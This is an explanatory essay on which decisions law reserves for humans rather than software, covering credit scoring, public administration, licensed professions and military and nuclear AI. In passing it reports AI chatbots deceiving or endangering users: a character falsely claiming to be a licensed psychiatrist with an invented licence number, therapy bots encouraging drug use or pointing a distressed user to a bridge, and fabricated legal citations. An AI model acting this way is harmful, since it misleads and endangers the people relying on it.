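The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The opposite ruling would also have left OQ unable to get the score explained, because SCHUFA could have refused on the grounds that it had decided nothing, and the bank had not calculated the score.

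This prevents companies from avoiding the rule by having one company's software effectively make a decision that another company's employee announces. It also restores part of what the Parliament lost in 2014, because a score on which a lender relies heavily can fall under Article 22 even though a person makes the final decision. Noguera expects the reasoning to spread to insurance, housing, health and employment.

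Under the judgment, the same score can be a decision when one bank treats it as conclusive and only information when another weighs it against other evidence, as Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). This is awkward for SCHUFA, which has to tell people about automated decisions when it obtains their data, before it knows how its customers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and points to American law, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are used.

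The Court of Justice also did not require a bank employee to consider OQ's application more carefully. If an exception covers the scoring, software may continue to do it, subject to the safeguards. The German court doubted that Germany's scoring law was a valid exception, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court. The most certain benefit for borrowers is a right to an explanation from the company that calculated the score.

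### How France opened its administration to software

France used the exception for decisions authorised by law to relax its own rule. An act of June 2018 allowed administrations to make individual decisions by software alone. Lanna (2026), in *France*, writes that the law had previously forbidden such decisions, though the 1978 ban never covered all of them. It applied when software profiled a person to judge their behaviour, but not when it calculated a tax bill from declared income.

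Legislators disagreed about how much automation to allow. In *Amendement n° COM-60*, the Senate's rapporteur, Joissains (2018), proposed allowing full automation only where the administration had no discretion. This would have matched the 1975 commission's exception for decisions that were automatic anyway. The Senate's law committee adopted the amendment, but the final act did not include it.

The act relies on conditions instead. Software may not use sensitive data for these decisions. The administration must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms they can follow, how it was applied to them. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) spelled out this duty. Software alone may not decide an administrative appeal. A fully automated decision must disclose that an algorithm was used, or it is void. This is a stronger penalty than the platform directive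 provides for a dismissal by software.

A group of senators challenged the act. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld its permission for fully automated administrative decisions, but added that an administration may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without its control and approval. This excludes a system that keeps learning, without supervision, from the cases it decides, but still allows one that engineers train, freeze and check before use.

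French authorities now use algorithms to calculate family allowances, assess unemployment benefits and allocate university places, according to Lanna. Not all of these processes are fully automated. Under the older rules, the French data protection authority found that the previous university admissions system broke the ban on solely automated decisions, and ordered universities to introduce meaningful human intervention.

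The rule for courts remains, now as Article 47 of the amended act. When a decision involves judging a person's behaviour, a court still may not base it on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule still omits the word "sole", so it applies even if the processing is only part of the basis for the decision. Morocco and Senegal have adopted the same distinction between courts and other decision-makers.

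In a December 2019 answer reproduced in *Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022), a minister called Article 47 the main guarantee against a fully algorithmic justice system. The minister also objected that the error rate in an experiment involving European judges had never fallen below 20%, which was too high even for a tool that only helps people decide. Better software can overcome that objection, but Article 47 sets no accuracy threshold above which a court may use an automated profile.

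### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The act classes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring, welfare and policing as high-risk. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system safely.

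An employer could meet all of these requirements with software that ranks and rejects applicants while a trained supervisor watches for faults. Most of Article 14 of the AI Act therefore requires human oversight but does not reserve the decision for a person. If the rejections are solely automated, the employer must also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force.

Article 14(5) comes closer to reserving a decision for people. It concerns remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

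The two people confirm only an identity. Article 14(5) does not specify who decides what to do next, so it reserves for people one step towards an arrest, while other law governs the arrest itself. Two checks also provide less protection than they appear to if both people see the same blurred image and suggested name, since they may well make the same mistake. The act requires them to verify the match separately but does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer.

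The two-person requirement has a broad exemption. EU or national lawmakers may waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to detention or deportation.

### The "reserve of humanity"

Administrative lawyers in Spain and Italy have based their arguments on the nature of public power. The Spanish scholar Juli Ponce Solé proposes a *reserva de humanidad*, or reserve of humanity, which would keep discretionary decisions with officials. He argues that good administration requires officials to weigh the facts and interests of a case with some empathy for the people affected, and that software cannot do this. Like Engin and colleagues' Non-Delegable Core, his proposal does not cover routine work, so software could still renew a parking permit.

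Spain's general law, Law 40/2015, does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation. Article 41 defines automated administrative action as an act carried out entirely by electronic means, without the direct intervention of a public employee. It requires the government to name the body responsible for specifying, supervising and auditing the system, and the body answerable if someone appeals. Catalonia's Law 26/2010 is stricter and allows automation only for acts that officials can program using objective criteria. In practice, this comes close to reserving discretionary decisions for people, though much depends on what counts as objective. An agency can turn "serious hardship" into a points score and then claim that the criterion is objective.

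In Italy the idea developed through lawsuits over a school recruitment scheme whose algorithm sent some teachers to posts far from home while lower-ranked teachers got the places they wanted. In 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted that public bodies could use algorithms, even for discretionary decisions. But it drew from Article 22 a principle of "non-exclusivity", which requires human involvement capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision. This is weaker than Ponce Solé's proposal, because an official can have the power to refute a decision without being the one who makes it.

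Under Italy's AI law of September 2025, AI in public administration may only support the official, who remains solely responsible for the decision. In the courts, only the judge may make decisions on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. This rule is firmer than France's Article 47 because it names the person who must decide and applies whether or not the software profiles anyone. But it also lets the judge use more kinds of tool, so a judge could technically comply by merely adopting a draft written by software, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

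### Can arbitration avoid the rule for judges?

Parties who want a machine to settle their dispute might try arbitration, in which they agree to accept a private arbitrator's ruling. France's Article 47 restricts court decisions, and it is not clear that it covers arbitrators' rulings. If this were the only rule, a company could avoid the restriction by taking its disputes to arbitration.

In France, the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in domestic arbitration. A March 2019 law also bars online arbitration services from relying solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data. A service that uses any such processing must tell the parties and obtain their express consent.

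The French code requires arbitrators to be natural persons in domestic arbitration but does not extend this rule to international arbitration, and both the GDPR and the 2019 law concern personal data. Two companies in an international dispute over the price of steel might therefore be able to agree to use a machine as their arbitrator. An individual has more protection because Article 22 of the GDPR also binds private bodies, though it has exceptions for contract and consent.

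The AI Act does not fill this gap by reserving the decision for a person. It classes systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, along with similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The duty of oversight therefore applies to them. A recital states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but recitals guide interpretation and do not themselves create obligations.

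A winning party may also need a court's help to collect the money. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, but a court may refuse to enforce one that conflicts with its country's public policy. A judge could refuse an award with no human author on that ground. The American Arbitration Association has so far avoided this problem. Its AI arbitrator, introduced in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone, drafts awards that a human arbitrator reviews and issues.

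## Which decisions do professional codes and licensing laws reserve?

In California, only a natural person with a licence may practise medicine. The rule began as a way to keep out untrained people, but it also stops software from diagnosing or treating a patient on its own (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). Doctors may use AI as a tool if they still treat the patient as a reasonably careful doctor would.

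Licensing laws reserve many decisions for people without mentioning machines, by making a named person responsible for the decision and having them sign the prescription, court brief or drawing. A patient or client can sue that person, and a licensing board can suspend them or revoke their licence. If a manager approves a bad recommendation from software, the company may pay a fine, but a doctor who does the same can lose the right to practise.

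Licensing laws restrict who may make a decision, while Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to the person whom the decision affects. That person can waive the right by explicitly consenting to a decision by software, but a patient generally cannot make unlicensed treatment lawful by agreeing to it. A licensing board also doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain. The statute quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) lets a court stop unlicensed medical practice without proof that it injured anyone.

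Pennsylvania filed that petition in May 2026 against Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to customisable characters. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), it is the first case in which a state medical board has accused a chatbot of practising medicine. The state alleges that a character called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up licence number and offered to do psychiatric assessments. The company replies that its characters are fictional and that it warns users of this. No court had ruled on the allegations when Mondaq's *No AI Law, No Problem* described the case. The state relies on its ordinary medical licensing law, which would be harder to apply to a chatbot that gave the same advice without claiming to be a doctor.

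Licensing covers far fewer decisions than data protection law, because nobody needs a licence to refuse a loan or dismiss a courier. California had to pass a separate law, the No Robo Bosses Act, to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, as ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports. Any manager can provide the human involvement that law requires, whereas a licensing law requires a qualified person.

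### Insurers' denials of care

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Even before 2024, California barred any "individual" other than a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, from denying a request as medically unnecessary. Because the rule referred to individuals, it could be argued that software was not covered. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) resolved this by providing that, from January 2025, a software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity.

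SB 1120 specifies the person and the task much more exactly than the EU's platform directive does. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the circumstances of the case. When an insurer informs a doctor of a denial in writing, it must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

Insurers may still have software analyse requests and recommend an answer, as long as the software uses the patient's own clinical information and not just data about a group. The ban doesn't cover approvals, so software can apparently grant a request by itself. This makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. But SB 1120 doesn't limit how many denials one physician may sign in a day, which is a serious omission because insurers' doctors have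 signed them in bulk.

Two state regulators enforce the law, one for health plans and one for other health insurers. They can impose administrative penalties, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime. Insurers must also let the regulator inspect their software, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). The law covers managed care plans in Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, only if the state obtains any federal approval it needs and does not put federal funding at risk.

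Medical associations have supported this kind of rule. In 2023 the American Medical Association called for a person to examine the patient's records before an insurer using AI denies care. In a statement published by Senator Becker's office, the president of the California Medical Association welcomed SB 1120 as a step towards preserving the relationship between physician and patient. The law protects patients from a denial that no professional has considered, but the physician who makes the reserved decision works for the insurer or its contractor, may never meet the patient, and can still overrule the treating doctor.

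### Therapy by chatbot

In August 2025, Illinois reserved an entire service, therapy, for licensed professionals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone else from providing therapy to the public or offering to do so, including through AI on the internet. Professionals may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills, keep notes and draft treatment plans, provided they review and approve the plans. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Therapeutic communication includes "reflecting" a client's thoughts, so the ban would also cover treating clients with ELIZA, the program that Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s.

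A client must consent in writing before a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session, but consent does not make the forbidden uses lawful. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

The act leaves two large gaps. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its detailed limits on using AI do not bind psychiatrists. It also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and, as Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* points out, it does not penalise people who ask a general chatbot for help. Clients can therefore still use ChatGPT for conversations that a therapist may not let software conduct.

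*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Judging by the comparison in the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026), some of these laws are narrower than a ban. Tennessee only forbids companies from presenting AI as a therapist, which doesn't stop them from offering software that does similar work under another description. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require a qualified professional to provide therapy. Nevada forbids companies from offering mental health chatbots and generally limits therapists to administrative uses of AI.

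Colorado allows AI to communicate therapeutically with a client only while the provider, the client and the system interact in real time, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI* (2026). Licensing boards may discipline a provider who breaks the law (Sullivan, 2026, *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*). The rule keeps a human present, but every hour of therapy still takes an hour of the therapist's time.

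On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 903, a therapy bill, objecting that it would have required clinicians to directly approve even routine screening results. He invited a narrower bill. The same day he signed AB 1979, which from January 2027 will bar health facilities and medical offices from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" for which the law requires a licence (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). An April version would have banned AI for any task that replaces a professional's judgment, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The word "independently" is open to the same dispute as "solely" in Article 22, since a facility can argue that a brief check by a nurse means the software did not act independently.

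AB 1979 does address a weakness of licensing: the licensed person often has an employer. It requires facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can still exercise independent judgment when software informs their care. Older limits on corporate ownership of medical practices had a similar aim. Utah, by contrast, has suspended some licensing enforcement for companies that test AI prescribing.

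### What lawyers may not hand over

Courts have caught many lawyers relying on AI, because a judge can look up a citation. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief drafted with ChatGPT in which 21 of the 23 quotations were fabricated. The Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass Senate, head to Assembly* describes the ruling as one of many like it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) reports that a researcher has documented 1,641 decisions involving material invented by generative AI, most often citations.

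In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association said that lawyers may use generative AI to produce a first analysis or draft. They may not rely on the tool alone to advise a client, negotiate a claim or do other work that calls for a lawyer's personal judgment. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, and the lawyer remains fully responsible for the result. The ABA is a voluntary body, and its opinion isn't binding in itself because state bars and courts discipline lawyers under their own rules, though most states follow the ABA's model rules.

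California enacted a similar limit in SB 574, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Its central sentence, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), is "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The statute defines neither "delegate" nor "the practice of law".

Fraser (2026), in *California SB 574*, warned before the bill passed that its ban could cover much of what lawyers already do with AI. California courts have long treated giving legal advice and drafting contracts as the practice of law, and have applied the term to software that gave customised suggestions for completing court forms. The ban makes no exception for work a lawyer supervises. *SB 574 Advances* (2026), by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, instead predicts that the ban will do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool.

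The rest of the statute supports the milder reading. It sets conditions for an attorney who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law", which would be pointless if all such assistance were illegal. Read this way, the ban would apply to a firm that let a chatbot advise clients with no lawyer checking the advice. But such a firm would probably breach its duty of competence even without the ban, so the ban may add little beyond a clearer warning.

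The ban comes with more specific duties. Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify what the AI produces and must disclose its use in the documents they submit to the court. A responsible attorney must have "personally verified" every citation in a court filing. An earlier version said "personally read and verified". With "read" removed, a lawyer may be able to comply by confirming in a database that the case exists, without learning whether it supports the argument.

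The State Bar can discipline lawyers who breach their duties, and courts can sanction a filing with unverified citations. But the lawyer normally gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing first, whether the opposing side or the judge raises the problem. Doing so may avoid a penalty.

SB 574 is stricter with arbitrators, who may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. The American Arbitration Association, whose AI arbitrator drafts awards for a person to review, opposed the bill unless it was amended and warned that it could impede responsible uses of the technology. The law's effect on that service in California will depend largely on whether drafting the reasons for an award counts as part of deciding it. An earlier version would have made judges disclose their reliance on generative AI, but the final law only directs the body that writes the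 courts' rules to revisit its existing standard.

Both of the law's bans on delegation cover only generative AI. An arbitrator who followed a simpler program that only predicted the damages might not break the law, even though that program would influence the result more than one that drafted the award's opening paragraphs.

### The engineer's seal

A licensed engineer in the United States signs and seals the plans for a bridge or large building to take professional responsibility for them. The signer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which California's Professional Engineers Act defines as independent control and direction of the investigation or design, using initiative, skill and independent judgment. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control.

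Engineers may delegate drafting and calculation, and have used software for both for decades. They may not seal a finished design that they had no part in directing, though some states let an engineer adopt another's work after a thorough review. The engineer's role resembles that of the driver in Chiodo and colleagues' route-planning example who helps plan the journey from the start, rather than the one who accepts or rejects a single route. Being involved from the start gives the engineer a better chance of noticing a bad assumption before the rest of the design depends on it.

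State boards enforce the rule. Their best-known sanction followed the July 1981 collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same continuous rods. The steel fabricator's drawings hung the lower walkway from the upper one instead, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved those drawings without calculating the effect.

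The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Missouri still revoked the licences of the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, and of Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Much the same reasoning would apply to an engineer who blamed a faulty connection on design software. The threat of losing a licence gives engineers a strong reason to check such work, but no one checked these connections in time.

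### Do these rules protect the public or professionals' incomes?

A rule that keeps software out of a profession also protects its members from a cheap competitor, and supporters of these laws have sometimes said so openly. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) lists "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers among the law's benefits. Associations of therapists and psychologists and a health workers' union were among the sponsors of the vetoed California bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 903*. A nurses' union sponsored AB 1979. A Californian union leader said a related bill would ensure AI tools "do not replace our jobs", in a statement from National Nurses United (2026).

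The opponents had money at stake too. Hospitals, health insurers, chambers of commerce and the medical software company Epic opposed AB 1979 or sought amendments. Among professional groups, the California Dental Association opposed the bill and the California Radiological Society wanted changes. They may have objected because many dentists and radiologists own their practices and would keep any savings from automation, while most nurses are employees. The Medical Board of California cautioned that its list of positions might predate the latest amendments.

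Research on occupational licensing gives the income objection considerable support. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger, 2013) estimated that American workers with a required licence earned about 18% more than comparable workers without one. A 2015 White House report, *Occupational Licensing*, reviewed 12 studies and found that stricter licensing improved quality in only two. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) studied states that let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision. The price of a routine child check-up fell by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums.

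But licensing has sometimes saved lives. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson and colleagues found that early twentieth-century American laws requiring midwives to be licensed cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that nurse practitioners in veterans' emergency departments kept patients longer than physicians did and had worse results. The two findings on nurse practitioners are compatible, since difficult cases are much more common in an emergency department than at a child's routine check-up.

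These studies compare people with different training or licences, so they can justify testing whoever does the work, but not excluding software that passes the test. Evidence of harm from chatbots has the same limit. Popular Science describes one chatbot that, acting as a therapist, encouraged a user posing as a recovering addict to take methamphetamine, and another that named a tall bridge to a user who had just lost a job. Those failures, from 2025 or earlier, are good grounds for keeping such products away from patients, but they don't show that a safer successor should be illegal. Permanently reserving the work for humans requires one of the other arguments, such as the need for someone who can answer for the decision.

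These laws also differ greatly in how much they harm the public. Illinois, like the rest of the country, has too few therapists to meet demand, so some people will have no therapist at all if the law bars AI from the role. SB 1120 also gives physicians extra work, but only when an insurer wants to refuse care. Software can still approve care, so patients lose little, even if a doctor earns a fee from the rule.

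## Which decisions about the use of force are reserved, and do rival states keep to it?

The United States and China have both declared that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No written agreement of this kind covers drones, missiles and other conventional weapons, and American policy allows some of them to select and attack targets on their own. A government that keeps a decision for people may end up slower in a war than a rival that automates it, and no authority above states can bar the rival from doing so, as a licensing board can bar a professional from practising.

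### The decision to launch a nuclear weapon

Section 1638 of the American defence act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One safeguard, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, is the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. A launch is therefore a reserved decision on paper, because a person has to act before it can go ahead. But the section is legally weak. It carries no penalty, and its title, given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a non-binding opinion.

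The section also leaves room for AI in early warning and strategic communications, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section. The Defense Department had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision. Britain and France made a similar promise with the United States that year.

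A president can judge an attack only from what the warning systems report. The Pentagon's plan for linking its sensors and commanders, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). If software wrongly reported incoming missiles, the president would still make the final decision but might have only minutes to question the report and little evidence against it.

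In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this wording and China's summary of the meeting repeated it, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. The statement is not a treaty, doesn't define human control, and gives neither country a way to inspect the other's systems. There is no public evidence that either country has broken it, but an outsider would be unlikely to see a breach before a launch.

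In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer American rule, which would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban, from a separate bill, on using AI to choose nuclear targets (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). By mid-November, Congress had still not agreed on the defence bill containing the rule (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

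### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

For conventional weapons, the Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The revised *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This requirement concerns design and does not oblige anyone to approve each strike. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation", as DefenseScoop (2023) reports. A commander might switch on a ship's air-defence gun for the night, or send a group of drones to attack any tank in a valley. The commander has exercised judgment about the place, time and kind of target, and the software then chooses what to hit. Only semi-autonomous weapons must keep to targets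 or target groups that an operator has selected, and the directive lets the military use either type.

For many autonomous weapons, the directive does reserve for people the earlier decision of whether the armed forces may have the weapon at all. Senior officials must approve these weapons before development and again before use.

The word "appropriate" has never had a clear definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for not using the revision to clarify the directive, and an annotated copy from the think tank CNAS (2023) shows that the revision left the phrase unchanged. American officials have defended the flexibility by arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. They have a point, since nobody could approve every shot at a volley of incoming rockets, but this flexibility also means the standard can require very little human judgment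 in an emergency.

Pentagon planners already expect people to have a smaller role in targeting. A revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 without public disclosure, describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in a story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements can both be true because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described the present. The doctrine also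 warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for their operations.

In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). The Senate committee's bill would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and that the military keep records of how it selected targets. Operators would still only be "on the loop", meaning they could intervene but would not have to approve each attack.

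### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers said the army knew from an internal check that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

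The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its software as a tool for analysts and said its rules required them to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 in an hour. If a tenth were wrong, about 18 of those approvals would be mistakes, and checking whether the person was male would catch few of them. That would be rubber-stamping, and in practice humans would clearly no longer be making whatever decision the army's rules reserved for them. The evidence is limited, though, because the officers were few and anonymous, and the army disputed their description of the system. The officers also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets, so the hurry came at least partly from that pressure and not from any need to fire within seconds.

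American forces have worked at a similar scale, using Anthropic's chatbot to help identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but many analysts working in parallel could still have spent hours on each, so one cannot judge from the total how carefully anyone checked them.

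More time would help only if the reviewer had something to check. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that once AI takes over the analysis of intelligence before a strike, having a person at that stage achieves almost nothing. That is fair when the reviewer sees only a name and a score, but it seems too strong when the reviewer can consult the original footage or an independent report.

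### Can an AI supplier impose its own limit?

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tried to reserve some of these decisions for people by contract. It asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued (AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

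Anthropic's position combined two different arguments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company also wanted humans to make the final decision to use force, but this would truly reserve the decision for humans only if the requirement were permanent.

American law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons, so Hegseth's demand for any lawful use would leave the limits on them to the Pentagon's own policy. A good argument for this arrangement is that voters can remove a president whose military policy they dislike but have no such power over a software company. However, the department can relax the limits whenever it wants, because its directive is only a policy.

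Trump's memorandum of June 2026 strengthened the government's position. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It also calls for contract clauses that prevent companies from disabling an AI system, degrading it or blocking its use, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. A supplier that discovered a breach of its terms would therefore have no technical way to stop it. The military could also turn to a less demanding competitor.

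### The UN talks and the meeting in Shenzhen

Some weapons have already killed people without anyone choosing the individual target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, its operators had directed it to the station, and its software then apparently picked out the propane tanks.

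Governments have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty. In early September 2026, their draft rules would have required a person to verify any AI-identified target before a strike. On the last day of the session, the American and Russian delegations together got this requirement removed, along with requirements that the systems work predictably and reliably. Главком, again citing the Washington Post, reports that they argued for about 15 hours and brought roughly ten lawyers each, twice as many as other countries.

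The convention's members met again in Geneva in November and gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and because the convention works by consensus, a single objection can block a decision (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

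Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

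Even if both governments accept Bessent's account, they have committed to little. A person can be "involved" in a decision without making it, and nobody has said which actions are "major". A commander who sends drones to attack whatever they find in an area is involved, so the agreement might permit the same weapons as Directive 3000.09. Neither country is slowing down to follow a stricter reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. Seven weeks before the meeting, Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to prepare a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 (The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

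### Why has the nuclear rule drawn wider agreement?

Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are extremely rare, so having a person make them is almost no burden. Requiring a person to verify every target is a much greater burden for an army that attacks a thousand in a day. This difference fits what governments have accepted, including Bessent's limit to "major" actions. But rarity alone does not ensure that a decision is reserved for humans. Planners choose nuclear targets far less often than conventional ones, and usually not under fire, yet the Senate committee did not ban AI from that work.

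A nuclear power may also gain little from launching faster. Missiles on submarines would probably survive a first strike, so a government that has them can wait before it retaliates. Missiles in silos are more vulnerable, and a president who wants to launch them before incoming warheads arrive may have only minutes to decide. The Soviet Union was worried enough about a first strike to build Perimeter in the 1980s, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, Perimeter still left the final step to officers in a bunker, even though the Soviet Union had a strong reason to automate it.

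Speed helps explain why the nuclear rule covers launch decisions but not early warning. Sorting sensor data quickly gives leaders more time to think, which is a good reason to allow AI in early warning, but using it there also carries a risk. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. Petrov worked in early warning and had no authority to launch, so a rule that reserves only the launch decision for humans would have allowed software to do his job.

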